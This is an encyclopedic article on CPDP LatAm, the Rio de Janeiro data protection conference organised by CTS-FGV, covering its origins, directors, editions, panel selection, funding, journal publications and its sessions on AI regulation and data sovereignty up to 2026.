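# CPDP LatAm: the Latin American Computers, Privacy and Data Protection conference and its part in Brazil's AI debate

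## What CPDP LatAm is, who runs it and how it began

CPDP LatAm is a yearly conference on data protection and technology policy in Rio de Janeiro. The Center for Technology and Society (CTS-FGV) organises it. CTS-FGV is a research centre at the Rio law school of Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV), a Brazilian university and think tank. The conference is the Latin American edition of Computers, Privacy and Data Protection (CPDP), which meets every year in Brussels. Regulators, ministry officials, academics, company lawyers and campaigners attend to debate who may use personal data and on what terms. They have also debated AI since 2022, when it was the conference's theme. The first edition was in July 2021 and the most recent in August 2026.

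### The parent conference in Brussels

Research groups at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, the Université de Namur and Tilburg University founded the Brussels conference in 2007 as a non-profit platform. According to CPDP, 20 academic centres in the EU, the US and elsewhere now support it. Academics share panels with data protection authorities, companies and civil society groups, and the organisers say they "do not seek easy consensus". The legal body behind the event is Privacy Salon, a Belgian non-profit that Paul de Hert, Rosamunde van Brakel and Ulrich Seldeslachts set up in 2014.

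In 2024 the Brussels organisers added AI to their conference's name, making it CPDP.ai. ICANNWiki, an online reference work on internet governance, attributes the change to the growing commercial use of AI. The Rio conference has kept the older name, although it took AI as its theme in 2022.

CPDP allows conferences elsewhere to use its name if they work in coordination with its executive director. It says the arrangement is meant to spread its approach through regional networks and to "maintain quality and alignment". CPDP LatAm is the established example, and a CPDP Africa is in preparation in Namibia. It is less clear how much say the Brussels organisers have over an individual programme in Rio, since "coordination" could mean anything from veto power to occasional contact.

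### Why Rio, and why then

CTS-FGV launched in 2003 with a broader focus than privacy. Its declared mission was to study the legal, social and cultural consequences of new information technology. Intellectual Property Watch's *Centre Highlights Brazil’s Leadership In Intellectual Property, Free/Open Source Issues* (2006) listed the centre's projects, starting with intellectual property, access to knowledge and free software and ending with privacy. By 2019 the centre was also running CyberBRICS, which compares digital regulation in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa. Luca Belli, the law professor who directs CTS-FGV and coordinates CyberBRICS, announced CPDP LatAm.

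By then Brazil had a general data protection law, known by its Portuguese initials as the LGPD and dated 14 August 2018. It sets the conditions under which organisations may collect, keep and share information about identifiable people. Organisations need a legal basis for each use of this data, and people have rights over the data held about them, including the right to ask for a review of decisions made about them solely by a computer system. That right is one reason a data protection conference in Brazil would eventually discuss AI.

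Brazil had a data protection law, the LGPD, before it had an authority to apply it. In *Brazilian Data Protection under Covid-19*, Belli and Zingales complained that many of the law's provisions were unclear, that the public had little experience of data protection, and that no authority existed to say what the provisions meant. Nicolo Zingales, also a professor at the FGV law school, would become the conference's other organiser in Rio. The LGPD was due to take effect in 2020, as Digital Watch's *Value and regulation of personal data in the BRICS* recorded the year before. The national data protection authority, the ANPD, also dates from 2020, and Lefosse (2026), a Brazilian law firm, notes that it became a full regulatory agency only in 2025. Belli and colleagues were therefore planning their conference when Brazil had a statute but almost no settled interpretation of it.

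Other countries in the region were adopting or revising their own data protection laws, many of them after the EU passed its General Data Protection Regulation in 2016. The Council of Europe observed in 2021 that many Latin American countries were turning to it for help with drafting or to take part in its Convention 108, a data protection treaty that states outside Europe may join. Several of the hard questions concerned what happens to data when it leaves a country, and a regional meeting could address these more easily than a national seminar.

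The clearest statement of those questions is the agenda of a side event that FGV ran on 27 January 2021 at the Brussels conference, which was held online that year. *CPDP LATAM 2021* (Palazzi, 2021) reproduces the programme, which listed cross-border data flows, new legal frameworks, good and bad practices in the region, the pandemic's effects on data protection, and "adequacy", the procedure by which one jurisdiction accepts another's protection as good enough for data to move freely between them. The speakers included a director of the ANPD, which was then only months old, and lawyers from Argentina and Brazil. FGV presented the session as "opening the path" to CPDP LatAm.

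### The starting date

No edition of CPDP LatAm took place in 2019, although that year is sometimes given as its starting date. The mistake may come from the panels that FGV's researchers were already holding at the parent conference in Brussels. CyberBRICS ran one there in 2019 and another on 23 January 2020. The notice for the second, *CPDP Data Protection in the BRICS*, lists Belli among the speakers.

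Luca Belli made the first public call for a separate conference in Rio in an email to an academic mailing list. The email's opening lines give the dates as "from the 23rd to 25th of June" without the year, which may have added to the confusion. The list of deadlines further down gives the full dates, with proposals due on 10 April 2020 and the conference planned for 23 to 25 June 2020. A first BRICS Data Protection Summit was to take place alongside it on the opening day.

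Because of Covid-19, the organisers postponed the first edition to June 2021, still in Rio and still on the theme of democracy, innovation and regulation, as they announced in CyberBRICS's *CPDP LatAm 2020*. By the time of the January side event, they had moved it again, to July. The conference took place from 14 to 16 July 2021, according to the Council of Europe, whose head of information society, Patrick Penninckx, spoke in the opening plenary.

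The first edition met online. FGV advertised the 2022 edition as the second, and the first to take place in person. The BRICS summit was reduced to a two-hour online session on the afternoon of 15 July 2021, and its subject had also changed. According to CyberBRICS's *BRICS Data Protection and Digital Sovereignty Roundtable*, the speakers were to present papers on digital sovereignty, with cases from China, India and Russia. Digital sovereignty is, broadly, the ability of a country or people to decide how the technology it depends on is built and governed. Five years later, the idea appeared in the title of the whole conference.

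### The editions so far

The sources for the dates and themes are not equally strong. FGV Rio Law's *3rd edition of CPDP LatAm* is an account of the 2023 conference written after the event, and a journal *Editorial* (2023) gives the same two days. The 2022 dates come from an advance notice, FGV's *CPDP Latam 2022*, and the 2024 dates from an invitation by Belli (2024). The 2025 dates come from a funding resolution that Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, CGI.br (2025), passed about two weeks before the conference. FGV's *CPDP LatAm 2026* gives the 2026 dates, and a participant's report, Data Privacy Brasil's *The Data Trilemma*, confirms that a panel met on 13 August.

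| Year | Dates | Theme | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14–16 July, online | Data Protection in Latin America: Democracy, Innovation and Regulation | No figure found |
| 2022 | 12–13 July (as announced) | Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection in Latin America | No figure found |
| 2023 | 19–20 July | Data Protection, Cooperation and Innovation in Latin America | Planned: 28 sessions, over 100 speakers, 23 countries |
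| 2024 | 17–18 July (as announced) | Data Governance: From Latin America to the G20 | Planned: 29 sessions, over 90 speakers, 24 countries |
| 2025 | 16–17 July (as announced) | Data Governance for Development and Democracy in the Global Majority | No figure found |
| 2026 | 12–13 August | Data Governance for Digital Sovereignty, Cooperation and Interoperability | No figure found |

The 2023 figures come from Belli's *CPDP LatAm + 20 years of CTS-FGV*, an invitation sent out before the event, and the 2024 figures come from the following year's invitation. Both count the speakers and sessions on a programme, so they don't measure the size of the audience or record who failed to turn up. They suggest that the conference stayed about the same size, with one more session and one more country in 2024 but a slightly smaller round number of speakers.

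Every conference theme through 2023 contained the words "data protection", and every theme since 2024 has used "data governance" instead. The newer term is broader and covers the rules and institutions that determine who may collect, use and share data of any kind, including industrial and government data that don't identify anyone. Belli tied the 2024 theme to Brazil's presidency of the G20 that year, and the conference was an official side event of the T20, the G20's group of think tanks. The 2025 and 2026 themes kept the broader term after the presidency ended.

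The organisers also often add a day for a separate event. In 2023 they announced one on 21 July for the twentieth anniversary of CTS-FGV, and in 2024 one on digital sovereignty. For 14 August 2026 they planned a satellite event on the risks of artificial intelligence, which is why some documents give the 2026 conference three days and others two. CGI.br (2026) dates it 12 to 14 August, while the Paraguayan digital rights group TEDIC, which was sending a speaker, gives only the 12th and 13th.

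### The directors, and Danilo Doneda

CPDP LatAm has five directors, according to ICANNWiki's *CPDP LatAm*. Belli and Zingales are from FGV. The other three are Paul de Hert and Rosamunde van Brakel, both of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, and Dara Hallinan of FIZ Karlsruhe, a German research institute. De Hert and Hallinan are also directors of the parent conference in Brussels, and CPDP's *Organisation 2025* lists Belli, as director of CPDP LatAm, on that conference's extended programming committee.

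The five people named probably do not share the work equally. Belli and Zingales were scheduled to moderate the opening plenary in both 2023 and 2024, Belli sent out the invitations, and the 2023 journal editorial names only the two of them as organisers. There is no comparable evidence of the European directors working on a Rio programme, though any advice or introductions they gave would leave little public record.

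Belli and Zingales (2024), in *Cooperation and innovation to build meaningful data protection in Latin America*, also name Danilo Doneda as "one of the founders of CPDP LatAm" and recall that they opened the 2023 conference with a homage to him. Doneda, a lawyer and professor, had died on 4 December 2022 at the age of 52. While he worked at the Ministry of Justice, he coordinated the draft bill that became the basis of the LGPD, according to the *Nota Pública de Pesar* of the São Paulo bar association (OAB-SP).

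Doneda also had the contacts a regional conference needs. Bryant's obituary, *Privacy community mourns death of Danilo Doneda, Brazilian data protection ‘trailblazer’*, quotes a colleague who called him "a channel" between Brazil and the Spanish-speaking countries. Such contacts matter because Brazil's language and much of its legal debate set it apart from its neighbours.

Doneda's role in the conference itself is less clear. The description of him as a founder comes from a tribute by his two colleagues, which does not say how the three divided the work. Other facts are consistent with that description. He moderated the BRICS panel in Brussels in January 2020, shortly before the call for the Rio conference went out. He edited *Proteção de dados na América Latina* (2021) with Belli, Zingales and two other scholars, and its subtitle repeats the theme of the conference's first edition with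 Covid-19 added. FGV announced him as a speaker for 2022, the last edition in his lifetime. The conference now gives a Danilo Doneda Award.

### A leading conference?

FGV calls CPDP LatAm "the leading conference on data governance, privacy, and technology in Latin America". ICANNWiki uses the same sentence word for word, so it is hardly an independent assessment. In 2022 Belli went further, calling it "the only conference in Latin America offering a multi-stakeholder approach to data governance". "Multi-stakeholder" means that government, business, academia and civil society all take part.

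CGI.br and NIC.br, the organisation that runs Brazil's internet domain registry, make a similar claim for an older event in São Paulo, their yearly Seminar on Privacy and Personal Data Protection. The notice for the 2026 edition, CGI.br's *17th Seminar on Privacy and Personal Data Protection*, calls it "currently the most prominent event in Brazil in this field". The seminar is about a decade older than CPDP LatAm. Its 2025 edition celebrated 15 years of discussions, according to CGI.br's *16th Seminar on Privacy and Personal Data Protection*. It is free to attend, and in 2026 it was due to open on 31 August, less than three weeks after the Rio conference closed.

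The two claims do not strictly contradict each other, since one is about Latin America and the other about Brazil, but the support for them differs. CGI.br justifies its claim by saying that its seminar played a significant role in the development of the LGPD. This is the organiser's own account, but the chronology allows it, because the seminar had been running for years when the law passed in 2018. CPDP LatAm first met almost three years later, so it could not have contributed to the law. Luciano (2023), an outside attendee, also called the seminar "already well-established" in *CGI.br’s and NIC.br’s Privacy and Personal Data Protection Seminar*, but regretted how few panellists came from outside the data protection field.

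Belli's "only" is the weakest of the three claims, because CGI.br describes its own seminar as bringing together the same mix of lawyers, government, business, civil society and scientists. CPDP LatAm does stand out for its regional reach. The plan for the 2023 closing plenary put officials from the Argentine, Mexican and Uruguayan data protection authorities on a panel with two Brazilian ministries, and FGV's later account confirms that the Mexican and Uruguayan officials took part. This supports calling it a regional forum with access to regulators, but FGV gives no measure for checking whether it leads the region.

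The organisers of these events cooperate as well as compete. CGI.br approved money for CPDP LatAm in both 2025 and 2026. It had earlier approved money for another São Paulo gathering, the Data Privacy Global Conference (CGI.br, 2023). Demi Getschko, the chief executive of NIC.br, sits on CPDP LatAm's scientific committee.

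## How panels and papers are chosen, paid for and published

Most sessions at CPDP LatAm begin as proposals from outside organisations. FGV says it builds the programme from panels and papers that participants submit. The organisers choose among these proposals and appear to put together the opening and closing plenaries themselves.

### Three conferences in one

CPDP LatAm combines the Latin American editions of three conferences. CPDP hosts debates among government, business, academics and campaigners. MyData covers technologies and methods that help protect personal data. At the Privacy Law Scholars Conference, academics discuss research in progress.

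Belli's 2020 call gave each of the three parts its own day. The first edition followed that plan, according to *CEDIS has a panel selected and members participate in an international event*, a report by IDP, a Brazilian higher education institute whose research centre, CEDIS, took part. Since 2022 the main conference has lasted only two days, so the parts can no longer have a day each. FGV still described the same three parts in 2026, but they are hard for outsiders to tell apart. For example, one panel in 2024 dealt with privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations use data while exposing less about the people in it. That is close to MyData's subject, but the panel's organiser, the US think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes it in *CPDP LatAm 2024* (2024) simply as its panel at the conference.

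### From call to programme

The organisers issue one call for panels and another for papers, each in Portuguese, Spanish and English. In 2020 the panel call covered CPDP and MyData, and the paper call covered CPDP and the Privacy Law Scholars Conference. Panel proposals and paper abstracts were due on 10 April, and the organisers promised an answer by 30 April. Those whose panels were accepted then had until 30 May to finish organising them.

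The timetable was tighter in 2024. In his reminder, Belli gave the deadlines as 15 May for sessions and 25 May for papers. The conference opened on 17 July, which left nine weeks after the session deadline to choose the panels, announce them and get speakers to Rio.

According to the 2020 call, a Multistakeholder Advisory Board selects the panels and a Scientific Committee selects the papers. ICANNWiki lists a few of the committee's members, including Olga Cavalli, co-founder of a training programme called the South School on Internet Governance, and Ingo Sarlet, a law professor at the Catholic university PUCRS. Sarlet also co-signs the editorials of a journal that publishes many of the conference's papers. The call doesn't describe how the board chooses between panels. Without a count of rejected proposals, it is also hard to judge how selective the conference is.

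The Brussels conference has much more explicit rules, which it set out for 2025 in CPDP's *Call for Panels Submission*:

- A panel should have one moderator and no more than four speakers, although the committee will consider exceptions.
- The panel must represent at least three countries, with no more than two people from any one of them.
- Lawyers, academics or commercial actors cannot make up the whole panel.
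- The organiser can fill at most two of the places, and each institution can ordinarily host only one panel.
- Nobody may speak on two panels.
- The organiser pays €1,500, which includes entry for the moderator and four speakers. Companies that want to organise a panel have to ask about sponsorship.

Rio does not seem to follow all of the Brussels rules. A 2022 panel had five speakers besides its moderator, and TEDIC announced the same staff member as a speaker on two panels in 2026. These are small departures, and Brussels allows some flexibility on numbers, but they mean we can't assume that the Brussels rules on balance also apply in Rio. It is unclear whether Rio charges a panel fee or treats companies differently from other applicants.

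### Why organisations run their own panels

An organisation that runs a panel can frame the question and put its own people on the stage. In 2022, for example, the Future of Privacy Forum hosted a five-speaker panel on how data protection law treats research that uses personal data to develop AI. The think tank reports in *FPF at CPDP LatAm 2022* (2022) that its own Katerina Demetzou moderated and her colleague Lee Matheson spoke. The other speakers were lawyers from Argentina and Brazil, a former head of data protection in Colombia, and an adviser to the board of the ANPD. The panel was an efficient way for a foreign think tank to meet people who interpret and enforce the law in the region.

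Data Privacy Brasil, a Brazilian research and advocacy group, did something similar in 2026 when it ran a panel called "The Data Trilemma" with the Diplo Foundation, which works on digital policy and diplomacy. Data Privacy Brasil supplied the moderator and Diplo one of the four speakers. The other three came from a US university, the digital rights group Derechos Digitales and Brazil's industry ministry. An advance notice listed the session under Diplo's name and gave its central question as whether keeping data inside a country gives that country real control or only "symbolic territoriality". The wording suggests that the organisers had doubts about data localisation.

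This limits what a session can show about opinion in Latin America. If everyone on a panel agrees, the region may agree, or the organiser may have invited people who already shared a view. A panel is much better evidence of what the named speakers and their organisations think. Even that evidence often comes from an organiser's report. Data Privacy Brasil says its article "expands on" the issues discussed, so readers cannot always tell what a panellist said from what the organisation added afterwards. The Future of Privacy Forum's 2024 report covers the plenaries and its own panel, at a conference with 29 planned sessions.

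Some of the people who organise the conference, or are close to it, also take part in its panels. CEDIS had a panel selected for the first edition while one of its directors, Danilo Doneda, was helping to organise the event. CPDP (2024) announced that Ine Van Zeeland, from the Brussels team, would join a panel on AI regulators with participants from FGV, the ANPD, the University of Chile and Data Privacy Brasil. This overlap doesn't suggest favouritism, since the field is small and these are obvious people to invite.

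### What outsiders can watch

The organisers livestreamed only the opening and closing plenaries of the 2024 conference, and planned to stream the following day's event on digital sovereignty. The Internet Society's *WEBCAST JUL 17-18* (2024) lists separate English, Portuguese and Spanish streams for the opening session. In 2022 the organisers recorded the Future of Privacy Forum's panels, but only the plenaries were online when the think tank published its report. The first edition, which met online, left a better record, with IDP linking to recordings from several parallel rooms as well as the closing plenary.

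The plenaries are therefore the easiest part of the conference to check, but they probably depend least on the open call. The two in 2024 included officials, academics, campaigners and company representatives. Belli's *CPDP LatAm + Digital Sovereignty in the G20* (2024) lists the UN's special rapporteur on privacy and the president of the ANPD for the opening, along with the data protection officers of Globo, a Brazilian media group, and Mercado Livre, an online marketplace. The Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems was due to give the keynote at the closing session, where the panel included a compliance officer from Huawei.

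### Who pays

The best evidence about money comes from CGI.br, which approved R$99,000 for the 2025 edition and R$95,000 for 2026. In both resolutions, it cited the event's relevance, its expected audience, and the importance of its themes for the development of the internet. There is no published budget, so these sums might cover most of the conference's costs or only a small part.

The 2020 call also offered travel grants to Latin American participants, who could apply on the form for their panel or paper. Such grants matter for a conference meant to be regional, because a campaigner from Asunción or Bogotá may find it harder to pay for the trip than a company lawyer from São Paulo. The call did not give the number or value of the grants, and that edition did not take place as planned.

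It is less clear what companies pay. Globo, Mercado Livre and Huawei had people on the 2024 plenaries, but without a list of sponsors, outsiders can't tell whether those companies sponsored the conference.

### Journals and the Danilo Doneda Award

Authors who present a paper can also submit it for publication, which involves a second round of review. The review is double-blind, meaning that the authors and reviewers don't know each other's names. The conference has no journal of its own and places its papers in existing ones, mostly as special issues:

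| Conference | Journal | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | *Computer Law & Security Review* | Five articles, an editorial and two forewords |
| 2023 | *International Review of Law, Computers & Technology* | Special issue; the editorial appeared online in June 2024 |
| 2023 | *Direitos Fundamentais & Justiça*, special number | Five articles in Portuguese |
| 2024 | *Direitos Fundamentais & Justiça*, no. 51 | Three articles in Portuguese |
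| 2024 | *International Data Privacy Law* | The articles in English |
| 2025 | None found | |

Belli's *AI and Data Protection in Latin America* (2023) lists the contents of the 2022 issue. The five articles cover Instagram's effect on the image of Brazilian women, discrimination by algorithms, the legal basis for training AI on personal data, AI regulation in Brazil, and automated decisions. A director of the ANPD and the UN's privacy rapporteur wrote the forewords. Belli and Zingales edited the issue, and Belli co-wrote one of the articles. Readers without a subscription can find free preprints on the conference's website.

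*Direitos Fundamentais & Justiça*, a Brazilian law journal, has the longest connection with the conference. Sarlet and Hartmann (2024), in *Nota Editorial*, date it to 2020, a year before the first edition met. The call for papers probably went ahead while the pandemic delayed the event. They also report that the 2024 papers went through an initial selection and then the journal's regular double-blind review. The double-blind review is important because Sarlet both runs the journal and sits on the conference's scientific committee.

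Spanish is less prominent in the journals than in the calls for papers. In 2020 the organisers told authors that *Direitos Fundamentais & Justiça* might publish papers in Spanish as well as Portuguese. But the editors describe the conference articles for 2023 and 2024 as being in Portuguese. The journal classes only two of those eight articles as foreign, and both have authors at Mexican institutions. Researchers elsewhere in Spanish-speaking America may be publishing in the English-language issues instead, as Pablo Trigo Kramcsák did in 2022, or submitting less.

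Belli and Zingales say the conference's Danilo Doneda Award honours their late colleague. Dora Doneda and Luciana Cabral Doneda were due to present it at the 2024 opening plenary, but the plenary announcements don't name the winner or explain what the award is for. The ANPD has a separate prize with the same name, which it first held in 2023, according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *Global Awards Entry Form 2025* (2025).

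### One paper from start to finish: "The thin red line"

The best-documented paper from the conference is "The thin red line: Refocusing data protection law on ADM", by Katerina Demetzou, Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna and Sebastião Barros Vale, who all worked at the Future of Privacy Forum. ADM stands for automated decision-making, in which a computer system makes decisions about people with little or no human involvement. The three submitted the paper to the 2022 conference, it passed double-blind review, and *Computer Law & Security Review* published it in the special issue.

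The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, had already presented preliminary results from a comparison of rules on automated decisions in the EU, Brazil, Japan, South Korea, South Africa, China and India. The paper covers four of these jurisdictions (the EU, Brazil, South Africa and China) as well as Mexico, Argentina and Colombia. It may have grown out of that project, with the new countries chosen to suit a Latin American conference, but the think tank does not say so.

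The paper examined how far data protection law already protects people when a computer system uses their personal data to make decisions about them. In EU law, the most obviously relevant provision is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The word "solely" sets a high bar. If a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and an employee considers the recommendation before deciding, the bank can argue that a person made the decision and that Article 22 therefore doesn't apply.

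"The Thin Red Line" argued that the bank would still have legal obligations. It first examined how European data protection authorities had enforced the GDPR in cases involving automated decisions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's summary in *FPF Paper, “The Thin Red Line …”* (2023), authorities had used the law's other principles, rights and obligations to protect people even when a system fell short of the Article 22 threshold. In the loan example, an authority could still ask whether the bank had told the applicant how it used their data and had treated them fairly.

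The second part of the paper covered the six countries outside the EU. All except Colombia had a specific provision on automated decisions. All six had general data protection laws broad enough to cover automated processing, whether or not a human was involved, with strong requirements for transparency and fairness. A Colombian could therefore have some protection even without an equivalent of Article 22.

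At least in the think tank's summary, the European part is based on what authorities did in actual cases, while the part on the other six countries is based mainly on what their laws contain. The latter part shows that a regulator in Brazil or Argentina could use general principles against a harmful automated decision. Whether a regulator would do so depends on its staff, budget and willingness to challenge a company.

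The paper won the article category of the 2023 Stefano Rodotà Award, which the committee overseeing Convention 108 gives for data protection research. The Council of Europe's *Congratulations to the winners of Stefano Rodotà Data Protection Award 2023* (2023) says the jury received 31 applications across the award's categories. Demetzou and Barros Vale presented the paper to the committee in Strasbourg that June.

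Zanfir-Fortuna used the occasion to argue that existing data protection obligations were "more pressing than possible future AI legislation" because they already applied to AI systems in use. This is a strong argument for enforcing current law while parliaments debate a new one. But data protection law covers only AI systems that process personal data, so it cannot replace a general AI law for harmful systems that don't.

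## What the sessions on artificial intelligence have argued

Katerina Demetzou and Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, who helped write "The thin red line", were working on its central question before they submitted the paper. In 2021, they were due to speak at the first CPDP LatAm on a panel about how far data protection law already governs AI. By 2026 the debate was much broader. Speakers in Rio were arguing about who controls the computers, models and data behind AI, and whether Latin American countries should adopt the technology on the terms available to them.

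### 2021: does the law already cover automated decisions?

The Future of Privacy Forum's advance notice for the panel, *At the Intersection of AI and Data Protection Law*, gives the date as 15 July without a year, which fits only the 2021 edition. Regulators were turning to new legislation for AI, and the think tank wanted to examine how far existing laws applied to automated decisions and to profiling, the use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person.

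Under the LGPD, a ride-hailing driver whose account is blocked because software flagged his trips as suspicious can ask for a review. He also needs an explanation of the original decision, because without one he can hardly show that the software got it wrong. The panel planned to discuss recent court rulings that had confirmed a right to such an explanation under the EU's GDPR, and then to compare the position in Latin America.

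The other speakers were Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor who had helped draft the LGPD; Eduardo Bertoni, who had been the first head of Argentina's data protection authority; and Simon Hania, the data protection officer of Uber, a company that might have to provide the explanations. The notice makes the organisers' view fairly clear by describing data protection law as something that "already regulates AI", but it doesn't give the individual speakers' positions.

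The right to a review, in Article 20 of the LGPD, was already law when the panel met. Three and a half years later, Brazil's regulator, the ANPD, was still asking for views on how to apply it. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership responded in January 2025 to the ANPD's consultation on AI and automated decisions under that article (CIPL, 2025).

### 2022: research data and trade secrets

Two panels in 2022 dealt with exceptions that could weaken these rights, one of them for research. Data protection laws often treat research more leniently than other uses of personal data, and may let researchers refuse a request to see or delete that data. If a university hospital trains a model on thousands of chest scans and a patient later asks it to delete hers, an exemption could let the hospital keep the scan.

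The case is harder when a company trains the model to sell it. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the speakers discussed whether research exemptions should cover the private sector at all, and what should count as research. They recognised that developers want the exemptions because they need good data to train and improve their models, but also that the exemptions could significantly increase the risk to the people whose data is used.

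Models need continual improvement, which makes the boundary between research and commercial use especially hard to draw. A company that updates its model every week with customers' data could describe much of its ordinary business as research. If regulators agreed, customers would lose rights over data the company was using commercially.

Regulators in the region were trying to define the boundary at the time. The ANPD had just published a technical study on the use of personal data for academic purposes and by research organisations. The panel also considered what the Ibero-American network of data protection authorities might do. The think tank's report doesn't attribute views to individual speakers, so it is unclear whether the ANPD's adviser and the private lawyers on the panel disagreed.

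The other panel, which Danilo Doneda moderated, asked how much a company must reveal about an algorithm before it can invoke trade secrecy. Article 20 of the LGPD requires companies to explain, on request, the criteria and procedures behind an automated decision, but it also protects commercial and industrial secrets. If a company withholds the explanation on those grounds, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

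Uber again sent a speaker, Flavia Mitri, its privacy director for Latin America. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil, Monica Tiemy Fujimoto of CEDIS and Demetzou joined her. They discussed whether a company must disclose its source code to explain a decision, and how much detail the company should give. Demetzou described cases in which European authorities had weighed people's rights under the GDPR against national trade secret laws.

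Source code is probably the wrong dividing line between what a company must disclose and what it may keep secret. The blocked driver would learn little from thousands of lines of it, but he could use a statement that the software had counted three cancelled trips as fraud. A company can often tell him that without showing a competitor how to copy its system. Explanation and secrecy are harder to reconcile when the criteria themselves are valuable, or when a detailed explanation would help people cheat. In those cases, an audit by a regulator may work better than disclosure to the driver.

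### Generative AI: a topic with few documented sessions

Generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content, became a conference topic in 2023. In his email, Belli listed it first among the subjects of that year's sessions, ahead of algorithmic discrimination and face recognition, but he didn't name a session on it. He did describe a panel called "Understanding the AI Governance Challenges", which was part of the separate event for CTS-FGV's twentieth anniversary. The planned speakers were Filipe Medon, Nina da Hora, Jamila Venturini and Eduardo Magnani, with Jess Reia as moderator.

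The clearest example of a generative AI session under the CPDP LatAm name was in Brussels, at the parent conference on 23 May 2024. According to the published description, which lists no speakers (CPDP, 2024), the panel was to cover how large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are trained and how data protection authorities were responding. It was also to compare Brazil's AI bill with approaches in India, the African Union and the Gulf states. The organisers called concerns about training data "unsolved", which suggests that the 2022 argument over research exemptions had not produced an answer that worked for chatbots.

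No session on generative AI is known from the 2025 edition, but one panel that year discussed researchers' access to companies' systems. NetLab UFRJ (2025), a research laboratory at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro, reports that its director, Marie Santini, presented an index of how openly social media platforms share data about advertising. The panel also discussed the lack of a specific Brazilian law on researchers' access and the loss of CrowdTangle, a Meta tool whose closure had made it harder to monitor advertisements and disinformation.

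### 2024: human rights and privacy-enhancing technologies

Human rights law can apply to AI systems that data protection law doesn't cover, because it governs how a state treats people, whatever kind of data the state uses. For example, a ministry might use software to decide which neighbourhoods get more police patrols. Even if the software used only crime totals for each district, with no names, it could still lead to discrimination against residents. A panel on 18 July 2024 was scheduled to examine what the Inter-American human rights system, which includes a commission and a court, requires of AI.

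In *Inter-American Human Rights Standards and AI* (2024), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, announced a session on how to adapt global guidelines to the region's circumstances. The planned speakers were Veridiana Alimonti of EFF, Fabio Soares Eon of UNESCO, Jamila Venturini of Derechos Digitales and Renata Mielli of Brazil's science ministry, with Pablo Palazzi as moderator. The official and the two campaigners could have disagreed about the government's own use of AI, but the announcement doesn't show whether they did.

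The panel on privacy-enhancing technologies, of which there is a fuller account, used food delivery as an example. One of the speakers, Camila Nagano, worked for the Brazilian delivery company iFood. A delivery company that wants to know which districts order late at night needs the times and places of orders, but not customers' names. It can replace the names with codes, although someone with the key could reverse this, or try to remove every link to an individual.

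The legal difficulty is knowing when the company has removed enough identifying information. Data that no longer identifies anyone generally falls outside data protection law, so a loose standard would free companies from their obligations while customers remained identifiable, but companies would have little reason to anonymise data if the standard were very strict. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the speakers agreed that clear standards for anonymisation were an important step towards wider use of these technologies. The ANPD, which had a speaker on the panel, had carried out technical studies to prepare guidance.

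The panel also discussed a finding from OpenLoop, a policy project run by Meta, that most data protection laws, including the LGPD, do not expressly address privacy-enhancing technologies. Reading the law confirms the gap, but legislators may not need to fill it, because a general duty to collect no more data than necessary may already encourage the use of these technologies. Meta and other companies that hold a lot of personal data could benefit if the law gave them explicit credit for using particular tools.

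AI itself was only a small part of the discussion. The speakers agreed that organisations should train their staff, set internal rules and explore these tools when developing or adopting AI models, and they asked regulators for more guidance. This was much less contentious than the trade secrets debate, perhaps because the technologies could let companies keep using data while satisfying regulators.

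### 2026: the "Data Trilemma"

At the opening plenary in 2024, speakers argued that data sovereignty should be a central value in regulating technology. The "Data Trilemma" panel on 13 August 2026 examined what that would require. In their abstract, Data Privacy Brasil and the Diplo Foundation complained that governments debated sovereignty, interoperability (the ability of different systems to exchange and use each other's data) and economic regulation separately, although cloud services, platforms and AI belong to a single chain of production. A trilemma usually means that one can have only two of three things, but the two organisations did not argue that in the abstract.

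#### Maciel: a data centre in Brazil is not enough

Marília Maciel of the Diplo Foundation divided AI into layers: hardware and computing power, models, the interfaces that let other software use them, and language and content. She argued that export controls and similar measures affect each layer differently and make it harder for poorer countries to get advanced technology and earn money from AI.

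Maciel accepted that keeping data centres, which are part of the hardware layer, in the country can help the government enforce its laws and can support the digital economy, but she denied that this was enough for sovereignty. If a Brazilian hospital keeps its records in a data centre near São Paulo owned by a US company, American authorities may be able to require the company to hand them over under the CLOUD Act, a US law.

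She also objected on economic grounds, arguing that developing algorithms and platforms creates more value than processing data, so a country can host many data centres while most of the profit goes elsewhere. She called for stronger competition rules for digital markets and an industrial policy that distinguishes foreign from domestic data centres and public from private ones. The distinction by ownership follows from her argument, because the hospital's exposure to US law depends on who runs the data centre.

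#### Rauen: a market for industrial data

Cristiane Rauen, who spoke for Brazil's industry ministry, agreed that attracting data centres was not enough. She wanted to tie that effort to a data policy that went beyond Redata, a special tax regime for data centres. By her figures, Brazil already had 554 data centres. Data Privacy Brasil reports that she cited a 2026 public consultation to argue that 86% of industrial data in Brazil goes unused, compared with 70% worldwide.

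She proposed creating "data exchanges", organised markets where companies could offer, find and buy access to non-personal data. A tractor manufacturer, for instance, might hold years of sensor readings on soil and engine wear that an AI developer would pay to use. The exchange would help the two find each other, agree terms and monitor how the buyer used the data.

The consultation gives the plan some support, since 81% of respondents wanted legal certainty and 62% wanted clear and standardised rules. But respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical of Brazilian industry. Also, 53% named the lack of a data-oriented culture as a barrier to sharing, which a new marketplace alone would not remove. The exchanges would also depend on the standard that the 2024 panel had found unclear, because a company would have to anonymise its customer records properly before selling them as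 "non-personal" data.

#### Rossini: open to everyone, useful to a few

Carolina Rossini of the University of Massachusetts wanted Brazil first to decide which strategic problems AI should help it solve, and then to set its investment priorities. Its choice of technical standards would then affect who held economic power. The report on the panel expresses the danger as a question: "who has the capacity to absorb what is being opened up?"

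If a city publishes all its bus and traffic data, a local start-up and a global mapping company can both download it. But the start-up may lack the computing power and engineers that let the global company turn the data into a product within weeks. A policy meant to reduce the large company's advantage could therefore increase it.

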